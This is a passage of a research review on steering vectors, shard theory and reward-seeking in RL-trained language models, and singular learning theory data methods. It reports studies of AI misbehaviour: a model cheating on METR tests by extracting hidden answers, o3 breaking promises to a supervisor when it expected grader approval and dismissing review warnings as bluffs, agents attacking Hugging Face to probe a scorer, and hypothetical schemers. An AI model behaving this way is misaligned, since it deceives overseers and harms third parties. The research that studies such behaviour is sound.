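Tan and colleagues found that the vectors worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, even though they had balanced the questions so that A and B were the desired answer equally often. That letter was A in some datasets and B in others. They found a similar bias with "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation in how well the vectors worked across questions in some datasets, but little in others.

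Braun tried to improve the vectors by changing the prompts used to make them, such as by adding instructions or five worked examples. The seven versions gave different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. None was clearly better, and each steered the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of test questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports the same pattern for seven prompt types, but it overlaps with the thesis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

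Braun concludes that better training data probably can't fix the problem and that difficult behaviours need a more flexible method than adding one vector. The result counts against bad prompts as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out bad questions, because all seven versions used the same datasets.

### Damage to other abilities

Panickssery and colleagues found that adding large multiples of a steering vector made the model's writing worse, which limits how far a weak vector's effect can be increased. Braun lists two possible reasons. Large multiples may produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training, so those layers can't process them properly. Or the vector's direction may also represent something unrelated to the behaviour, which then changes too.

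Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 570 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, so guessing would score 0.50. Without steering, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. With one of the seven vectors added or subtracted, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The researchers considered the damage at ordinary strengths minimal. But subtracting the vector for making things up, as a developer would want to do, gave the lowest score and cut the model's lead over guessing from 0.13 to 0.07.

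Models may also recover from steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that models steered away from their task sometimes returned to it mid-answer, while the steering was still on. Llama 3.3 70B did this 3.8% of the time and the smaller models less than 1%. Prompting could make these recoveries four times as common. Such recoveries might protect a model from tampering, but they could also undo steering that developers added for safety.

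The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that steering with a single vector will fail on more capable models. It compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people usually find unpleasant but don't act on. The comparison is mostly intuitive, and a recovery rate of 3.8% in one larger model is weak evidence for it.

### Steering against prompting and finetuning

Developers have little reason to edit a model's activations if they can change its behaviour by prompting it. Turner and Mark Kurzeja at Google DeepMind tested whether steering worked better than prompting on Gemini 1.5, a family of models from 2024. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

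Early tests suggested that CAA, which had worked on Gemini 1.0, did not work on Gemini 1.5. The researchers therefore used gradient descent to train a vector that made the right answer more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. This method, BiDPO, used 256 training questions. They compared it with putting the same questions and answers into the prompt, and with LoRA, a form of finetuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of extra weights.

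| Method | Gemini 1.5, first version | Gemini 1.5, second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

On the first version of the model, the steering vector was far better than prompting and almost as good as finetuning. The vector did about as well on the second version, but that version was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. An internal team that had strongly preferred steering to system prompts for its own task now strongly preferred system prompts, and Turner and Kurzeja ended the project.

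They also found mistakes in their earlier evidence. The vector had appeared to raise one score from 25% to 56% on another test, which asks a model to recognize made-up answers, but the labels were reversed and the vector had made the model worse. They also concluded that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was a poor test of truthfulness, and that a vector might only capture patterns in its answers. Turner called the outcome "largely negative" and said that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had been more right about steering than he had.

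Wu and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 with AxBench, a large steering benchmark. Prompting and finetuning consistently beat methods that edit activations, and methods based on sparse autoencoders were among the weakest. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. A researcher can steer the model by turning up one of these features.

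In the newest comparison, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on AxBench if researchers use labelled examples to choose and name the features. Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from picking the wrong feature. But sparse autoencoders were supposed to find features without labels, so relying on labels removes some of their appeal, and developers still have little reason to switch to a method that only comes close to LoRA.

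### Where steering is useful

For ordinary control of a model's behaviour, prompting is the sensible first choice and finetuning the second. Steering is most useful for learning about the model. A researcher who suspects that a direction represents some property can quickly test the idea by adding that direction to the model's activations and reading the output, although the result shows only what the direction can do when it is artificially added.

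Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used steering to find out what a model had been finetuned on. They ran the model on the first few tokens of random text before and after finetuning on a narrow subject, and subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones. Adding this difference to the finetuned model's activations made it write text similar to its finetuning data, even though the random text had nothing to do with the subject. An auditor could use this to look for undisclosed training, though training on a broad mixture of data may leave a less obvious trace.

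Anthropic has used steering in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos, a 2026 model. Strengthening the model's vectors for negative emotions made it take fewer destructive actions with its tools. Few people would have predicted a decrease, which is a good reason to test a vector before using it in a product.

Monitoring is promising because it avoids the side effects of changing the model. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether it wanted a small cake now or a larger one later, and compared each token of its answer with their vector for preferring immediate rewards. The words "just a small one now" matched the vector, while those about choosing the larger cake pointed in the opposite direction. Researchers have used persona vectors to make the same kind of measurement on whole answers and datasets.

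Turner still hopes to use steering for control in narrower cases, by adding a vector only when the input requires it. This would leave the model's other answers unchanged, but the vector would still have to steer the model correctly on the inputs that trigger it.

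## Shard theory and language models trained with reinforcement learning

In 2022, Turner argued that reinforcement learning probably wouldn't produce agents that mainly want reward. The argument left open what happens with language models, which already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Developers train these models on tasks such as fixing code, and a grader, usually automated, scores each attempt. By 2026, researchers could test whether these models repeat what earned high scores or aim for the grader's approval.

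### Rewarded habits and the grader's approval

Two students might always get top marks for different reasons. One has learned good ways to solve problems, and the other has learned to work out what the examiner likes. Their teacher wants short answers, and so far the examiner has too. Nobody could tell the students apart from their past marks, but if a rumour spreads that the examiner now prefers long answers, only the second student will start padding.

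Reinforcement learning can train a model only on rewards for its past behaviour. A commenter on LawrenceC's "Shard Theory in Nine Theses" compared this to hiring a dog sitter. The owner can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, but learns little about what a candidate who seems honest will do alone in the house.

Turner has since pointed out that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that prints the answers the tests expect. In reward optimization, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the stored reward value. His 2022 argument concerned reward optimization, and he thinks nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming.

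In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, whether approval is its final goal or a means to another. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer in *Reward is not the optimization target* instead requires a model to prefer reward to completing the task, but doesn't require it to represent reward at all.

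### Cheating on tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how many hours skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

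The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The uncertainty range for the 71-hour figure was 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

This much cheating shows that a model can score well without doing what its developers want, which supports the old worry about imperfect objectives. But it doesn't show why models cheat, since a model might look for hidden answers because that habit earned reward in training or because it is thinking about the scorer. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat.

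According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and others found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. So reward hacking can't always be a narrow habit confined to its original context. But OpenAI ran some of that study's tests on a version of its o3 model from late in training and found no misaligned behaviour. The results are compatible because o3 had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during the training OpenAI examined.

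### What models write about their graders

Models such as o3 write out their reasoning before they answer. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of this reasoning at several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. OpenAI looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. In one example, a model that must either falsify a log or admit a failure speculates about whether the scoring program searches for certain keywords.

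Metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In the alignment tests, the share of samples with explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

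Safety training had mixed effects. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing the bad ones down. In a test where high scores would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

A model's written reasoning is hard to interpret even when it mentions reward. Turner notes that "to get higher reward, I should do X" could be loose wording for doing well, an imitation of how AIs talk in stories, a step towards some other goal, or a real desire for reward. In the forum dispute *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus seemed to be obeying "an overpowering urge" rather than pursuing a goal such as satisfying a judge, because it wouldn't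 act on what that goal implied. In shard theory's terms, the behaviour would then be more like a reflex than a plan.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test. The model is told to give one kind of number, but a stray piece of text hints that the environment rewards another. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the finished o3. It still followed the hint when it was written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and sometimes even when the instructions said that doing so would be misaligned. When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, the model sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

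This test fits Turner's definition better than most tests do, because following the hint means failing the task. But the task is trivial, and the model reasons at such length about what its testers want that it may sometimes take the hint to be the real instruction.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the nonprofit Apollo Research wanted a test that didn't depend on what models write. They changed a model's beliefs about its grader and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

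The researchers finetuned each model on made-up news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated the grader's preference as a fact, because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognize a test. They trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write certain loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy swap these preferences.

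*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the grader gap as

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

where f is the feature, and the other authority always prefers the opposite of what the grader prefers. Merely reading a lot about list comprehensions might make a model use them more, but this would affect both copies and mostly cancel out. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

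Across 14 coding tests, the gap tended to grow over o3's training when the opposing authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed much less when two of those authorities opposed each other, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The researchers then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

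| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. If training had given it a fixed habit of finishing tasks at any cost, it would have broken most of its promises in both cases. The gap between the two cases was also larger for the late checkpoint in a second honesty test. The exact rates are less reliable than the gap, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

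Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Another reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which was consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned the tendency less deeply.

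These results count against the 2022 argument if it is read as saying that trained models ignore what their graders reward. They don't refute Turner's narrower claim, because in the promise test the model gets the grader's approval by finishing the task, so it never has to choose between reward and the task. The main o3 checkpoints also came before safety training, so the figures don't show how the released model would behave.

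### The incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood investigated, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Stealing the answers was a less likely motive, since the agents had already found a way to generate answers that would have passed.

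The agents held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer also checked how they had got each answer. Much of what they did next was meant to get past this nonexistent check. Their behaviour followed a belief about the scorer, as in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, but here nobody had planted the belief.

It's harder to say what each agent was pursuing. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, which a model pursuing only its own score shouldn't do. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

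### Later readings of the theory

Turner has withdrawn his argument that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to dominate an agent's values. In a language model, training can strengthen a reward-seeking shard from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

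Turner has also said what would prove him wrong. Given a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, a trained system would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, in varied situations. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Neither behavior would count if the system had been instructed or trained specifically to maximize reward. As evidence for his view, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could change its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

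The o3 results wouldn't meet this test, because the model predicts what the grader will favor without tampering with the reward signal. The test is fair to Turner's claim but narrow as a test of safety, since a model that breaks promises whenever it predicts approval for doing so is dangerous even if it never tampers with its reward.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that would produce the same behaviour in training. Another is a "kludge" of narrower aims that happen to earn reward, such as passing tests by any means and flattering the user. The kludge most resembles shard theory. A model that is a "schemer" behaves well in training so that it can pursue some long-term goal after release.

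Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also considers models motivated to keep influencing what the AI does, even when that means getting less reward. It suggests distinguishing between some of these motives with "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training in a sealed environment.

| Main motive | Likely response to a believable honest test |
|---|---|
| High reward now | Set its reward to the maximum |
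| Continued influence after training | Behave well, so that developers release it |
| A long-term goal of its own | Behave well, for the same reason |

The test works only if the model believes the offer, and after many disguised tests it has good reason not to. Training away the bad response could also leave a model that has learned to distrust such offers, or one that wants influence instead of reward.

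Readers of the toy-environment post disagreed about o3's motive. One argued that a schemer wouldn't follow the hint so openly, which suggested that o3 simply wanted reward. A researcher involved in the work replied that "we can't tell what it is". At that stage, training had given the model little reason to hide misbehaviour, so even a schemer might not have hidden it.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when training would favour reward-seeking. If a language model reasons about its grader in 1% of its attempts at a task, and succeeds in 60% of those and 40% of the rest, its average success rate is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 40.2%.

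If adjustable scores control both how often the model reasons about the grader and how good it is at the task otherwise, the initial pushes from training are

- towards reasoning about the grader: 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.4) ≈ 0.002
- towards ordinary skill: 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.24

The push towards ordinary skill is about 120 times as strong as the push towards reasoning about the grader, so the model may master the task before that reasoning has spread. With 100 different tasks, the result could change if reasoning about the grader helps equally in all of them and ordinary skills don't carry over. The pushes towards reasoning about the grader would then add up to about 0.2, while the push towards each separate skill would still be 0.24.

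This makes Chan's 2022 argument about training on many kinds of task more precise, and shows that it holds only if thinking about the grader improves the score and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Arithmetic also carries over between tasks, so a skill can be general without having anything to do with reward. *Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them.

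The discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* includes a more sceptical reading. One participant thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well, since they aren't maximizers and don't treat reward as their goal, but expects more intelligent and reflective systems to become more consistent, and perhaps to adopt a single goal, whether reward or something else. The o3 results weaken the claim that current models don't treat reward as their goal, at least for models before safety training.

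The part about reflection is untested, and it resembles Soares's objection from 2022. Another participant pointed out that shard theory predicts that planning shards will take control, and wondered whether it was only ever a theory of the stage before that. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that its model also leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives.

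### Gradient routing, distillation and recontextualization

While this argument continued, Team Shard, Turner's mentorship group at MATS, developed several new training methods. Turner and Cloud, who run the group together, list gradient routing, distillation for unlearning and recontextualization among the work of its successive cohorts.

Gradient routing controls which part of a network learns from which data. It multiplies the gradient in each training step by a mask m, a list of numbers that are usually 0 or 1:

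w ← w − η(m × ∇L)

Suppose an example about dangerous chemistry gives two weights the gradients 0.4 and 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.5. Without a mask, the weights would fall by 0.2 and 0.1. With the mask (0, 1), the first weight stays the same and the second still falls by 0.1. If every such example uses this mask, the knowledge should collect around the second weight, and developers can delete that weight after training.

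Developers can rarely label every relevant example, but MATS's *Team Shard* reports that the method can create useful structure without perfect labels. This is probably because once the chosen part of the network handles a subject, unlabelled examples of that subject cause smaller errors, so the rest of the network learns less from them.

Unlearning is training meant to remove a capability from a finished model. The model may stop showing the capability while most of the machinery for it remains in the weights, and a little further training can then bring it back. Distillation addresses this weakness by training a new network to imitate that model's outputs. Because the new network learns only from those outputs, its training doesn't push it to develop machinery for a capability the old model no longer shows. MATS reports that unlearning becomes robust when distillation follows it, though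 developers have to pay to train another network.

Recontextualization changes the prompt between generating an answer and training on it. The model first answers a prompt that discourages cheating, such as "write a general solution and don't special-case the tests". The developers then train it on that answer as if the prompt had allowed special-casing. This trains the model to behave well even when the instructions permit it to behave badly. The paper's main result is that the method reduces specification gaming without changing the specification, so developers can use it even when they can't repair a faulty reward.

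None of these methods requires shard theory to be true. MATS credits the theory with helping to inspire the group's discoveries, particularly steering vectors. Recontextualization has the clearest connection because, according to shard theory, training strengthens behaviour in particular contexts, and the method changes the context. Like the theory, gradient routing concerns what each update strengthens, but it would work just as well in a network with a single goal. Distillation for unlearning concerns a model's capabilities rather than the values that shard theory describes.

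### Formalizing shards

In its 2026 description of the group, MATS says the time "seems ripe" to give shard theory a firmer mathematical basis and invites theoretically minded applicants to help. This implies that the definition Chan and Lang asked for three years earlier was still missing.

Related mathematics has come from elsewhere. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats a model as a combination of subagents. It represents each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and studies when a combination can leave every subagent better off.

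Suppose two subagents choose dinner. The first gives pizza a probability of 0.90, pasta 0.07 and soup 0.03, and the second gives pizza 0.90, pasta 0.03 and soup 0.07. Logarithmic pooling multiplies their probabilities for each dish, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 1. Pizza gets 0.908, and the other two get 0.046 each.

If a subagent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the chosen dish, each subagent scores −0.381 under the combination and −0.386 when choosing alone. Both gain because the combination gives them slightly more of what they agree on. Simply averaging their probabilities would leave pizza at 0.90 and lower both scores to −0.403.

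The paper proves that simple averaging can never make every subagent strictly better off, and that no method can when there are only two outcomes. For example, if the only outcomes are pizza and pasta, two subagents that assign pizza probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would settle on a value in between, and the subagent that prefers pizza more strongly would be worse off. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every subagent better off.

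The paper also applies the theory to the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to play a benevolent character also strengthens an opposite, hostile one. In its analysis, drawing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent character alone, provided the changes are small.

This gives "a coalition of subagents" an exact meaning, which the 2022 posts did not. But a fixed distribution over outcomes doesn't include the past rewards or the contexts that define a shard. A formal shard theory would also have to explain how to find shards in a trained network and predict how further training would change them.

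## Choosing training data with singular learning theory

By the end of 2024, researchers could use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to see when a small network changed during training, but not which examples caused the change. They would need to know this to choose data as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues proposed. In 2025, researchers at Timaeus began to measure how the parts of a network respond to changes in its data. By early 2026, they were trying to work backwards from a desired response to the data that would produce it.

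### Susceptibilities

In physics, a material's susceptibility is how strongly it responds to an outside influence, such as a magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, defined a similar quantity for networks, with a change in the data as the outside influence. The definition has four steps:

1. Choose one part of a trained network, such as an attention head, and hold all the other weights fixed.
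2. Sample settings of that part's weights near their trained values, as for the LLC, and record how much each one raises the overall loss. Call this rise φ.
3. Shift the data slightly towards some other kind of text, such as computer code, which makes up a small share h of the new mixture.
4. Find how quickly the average of φ changes as h increases from zero, and divide by a constant that depends on the sampler's settings.

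Researchers don't have to sample again for every change in the data, because a standard result from statistical physics gives the answer from the original samples:

χ = −Cov(φ, loss on the new text − overall loss)

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to rise together.

Suppose a network's training data are half code and half prose, and its loss is the same on both. The sampler draws two settings of head A. One raises the loss by 1 on both kinds of text, and the other raises it by 5 on code and 1 on prose. The overall loss therefore rises by 1 and 3, and the loss on code exceeds the overall loss by 0 and 2. The covariance of these two quantities is (1 × 0 + 3 × 2)/2 − 2 × 1 = 1, and head A's susceptibility to code is the negative of this, −1. Adding code would make the second setting less probable,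 which would lower the average rise in loss.

For head B, one setting raises the loss by 1 on both code and prose, and the other raises it by 1 on code and 3 on prose. The same calculation gives the other entries in the table.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | −1 | +1 |
| Head B | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Baker and colleagues take a negative value to suggest that a head helps predict the text, and a positive value to suggest that it hinders prediction. But a positive value can also mean only that the head matters less for that text than for the rest, as with head A and prose.

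Baker and colleagues made a much larger table for the 3-million-weight language model from the earlier LLC experiments, using individual tokens in context. They looked for the combinations of tokens and heads that explained most of the variation. One combination separated the heads of the induction circuit, which completes repeated phrases, from the other heads. Researchers already knew about this circuit, so finding it was a good check on the method. But that combination accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the whole model, and most of the rest is a response that all tokens share.

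*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows these responses through training by plotting tokens with similar responses close together. The plots resemble a growing animal, and different training runs produce similar shapes. The plots also have an unexpected "spacing fin", in which space characters are arranged by how many spaces come before them.

Such plots can suggest patterns that aren't there, so it helps that Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, could change the fin by changing the data. The fin smeared out when they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, and a similar fin grew for brackets when they added long runs of closing curly brackets.

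In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied 780,000 tokens in context with Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights. They linked tokens that had similar susceptibilities and looked for groups with few links to other tokens. They found 510 clusters, including one for commas in lists of email addresses. Full stops fell into different clusters depending on whether they ended a statement or were decimal points.

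Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model, which suggests they reflect something real. The other half could be structure that sparse autoencoders miss, or artifacts of the method. The clusters also stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured them in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Later work extends susceptibilities to networks that learn from physical data and, in *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026), to simple abstract computers.

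### Tracing behaviour to examples

Developers may also want to know which training examples led a model to give a particular answer. The classical tool is the influence function, which estimates what would change if one example had slightly more weight in training. It requires dividing by the curvature of the loss in every direction. In singular models the curvature is zero in some directions, so the calculation would require dividing by zero.

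*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids this division by using a covariance over sampled weights:

influence of example z on φ = −Cov(loss on z, φ)

Here φ can be the model's loss on a test question. If parameter settings that do badly on z also tend to do badly on the question, the influence is negative, and training more on z should lower the loss on the question. For regular models with a lot of data, the result agrees with the classical influence function. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same formula to detect anomalies in how a model works.

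The classical method measures influence only in the finished network. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) argues that influence needs to be measured throughout training when a network learns in stages. For example, a picture of a dog might matter most while a network is learning to recognize animals, and much less once it is learning to tell breeds apart. A developer who measured influence only at the end could miss the examples that caused a structure to begin forming.

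### Extending the theory to reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is how far a policy's reward falls short of the best possible. The paper proves that the LLC of the regret governs which policies a generalized Bayesian posterior favours. This suggests that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a small grid world, regret dropped sharply as the LLC rose, the same "opposing staircases" pattern that Chen and colleagues saw in their toy model.

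The theory may also explain why the mouse headed for the corner instead of the cheese. Wang and Murfet suggest that "go to the corner" may be the simpler policy, so the posterior can give it more weight even though it earns less reward. This explanation depends on the unproved link between the posterior and gradient descent.

### Patterning

If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the averages of φ by dμ = χ dh, up to a constant factor. Patterning starts with the desired change dμ and solves for dh. Many values of dh would usually work, because there are far more examples than measurements. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest, dh = χ†dμ, where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ.

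In the example with two heads, suppose a developer wants to lower head A's average by 0.2. The smallest change is to raise the share of code from 50% to 60% and cut prose to 40%, since −1 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.2. This also raises head B's average by 0.05. No mixture of code and prose can lower both averages, so lowering both would require other kinds of data.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight model. They used susceptibilities to pick out tokens that engaged the circuit, which were mostly parts of repeated phrases. They then multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. Induction heads hardly formed when the multiplier was 0, but formed earlier and became stronger when it was 2 or 4. The models with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads, while the ordinary ones had one or two.

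This result isn't surprising, since a network can hardly learn to complete repeated phrases if it isn't trained on them. Wang and Murfet compared their models with ordinarily trained ones, so the experiment doesn't show that selecting data by susceptibility works better than simply searching for repeated phrases. Computing the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much compute as training the original model.

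The second experiment is more impressive. Small transformers had to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested, like (()), or not. The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets of each type. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that checks nesting gets nearly all of them right and one that only counts gets nearly all of them wrong.

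Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that affected the LLC of one rule more than the other. Strings that would be correctly nested without two extra closing brackets, such as (()))), raised the LLC of the nesting rule. The theory predicts that adding more of them should favour counting. The researchers trained 100 models on each of three datasets:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
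|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| More strings with almost equal counts | 49.7% |

Unlike the CoinRun levels with a moved coin, the three datasets contain no examples that distinguish the two rules, because both rules give the correct answer on every string. Changing the mixture of examples still changed which rule the models learned. That could be valuable in alignment, where developers may not be able to think of every case in which a good goal and a bad one would lead to different behaviour.

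The method was much better at removing the nesting rule than at promoting it, though. To promote it, Wang and Murfet had expected the strings with almost equal counts to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but the LLC fell for both rules, and it fell further for nesting. They suggest that their equation may have failed because it assumes tiny changes in the data, and they had removed about two-thirds of the original incorrect strings for this dataset.

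### A reward model with nine billion weights

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies patterning to a reward model, which scores answers to provide a reward for training. Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The paper uses the RM-Bench benchmark, where the better answer has this favoured style in the Easy part and the worse answer has it in the Hard part.

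They estimated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the model's loss on each part of the benchmark. They then solved for weights on the comparisons that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it from the same starting point, Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the average of five runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Patterning |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
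| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The new model relied less on style but wasn't more accurate overall. Adjusting the weights by length alone did far worse, so patterning did more than penalise long answers. The closest rival, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders to identify formatting features and then suppresses them. Its best gain on Hard was 13.2 points, on a different model, compared with 14.2 for patterning. SteerRM needs no training, whereas computing the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 GPU hours.

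The same data weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. The computation used to find the weights can therefore serve several models. More and better data can raise accuracy much further, since a Llama reward model that another group trained on about 40 million comparisons scores 93.5% on Hard.

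Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. They defined the target as benchmark losses, not as a circuit or rule inside the network. The experiment shows that patterning can change a chosen behaviour in a large model, but it doesn't identify the internal structure that changed.

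### From structure to values

Measurement has reached larger models than control over structure has.

| Result | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Estimating the LLC during training | 6.9 billion weights |
| Finding that susceptibility clusters stay coherent | 1.4 billion weights |
| Strengthening or suppressing a known circuit | 3 million weights |
| Changing which of two rules a model learns | Transformers with two or three layers |
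| Changing a bias on a benchmark | 27 billion weights, with data weights from a 9-billion-weight model |

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports the LLC estimates for the larger models. In Pythia models with more than 70 million weights, the LLC rose smoothly during training, so a whole-model estimate may give little sign of separate stages at this scale.

The sampling may also be unreliable in large models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B that they had identified separately by intervening on parts of the network. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions. When they held the weights close enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the sampler's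 starting assumptions. Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling. The reward model results suggest that the estimates can still be useful, but don't show that they are accurate.

Ji and colleagues found that the local curvature of the loss and the causal importance of the network's parts tended to change at the same times, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, so it is weaker evidence of where a particular mechanism is forming.

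Even with reliable measurements, researchers could control a model's values by controlling its structure only if further conditions held. They would have to identify the structure behind a value such as honesty, which is much harder to define than a rule about brackets. The available data would have to affect that structure without doing too much damage elsewhere. Gradient descent would have to track the Bayesian posterior closely enough, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis. The structure would also have to survive later training and keep shaping the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

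Someone would still have to choose the target. Wang and Murfet give the example "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data", but a model that met this condition might simply be bad at recognizing deception, including attempts to deceive it. Wang and Murfet describe such uses in alignment as "prospective".

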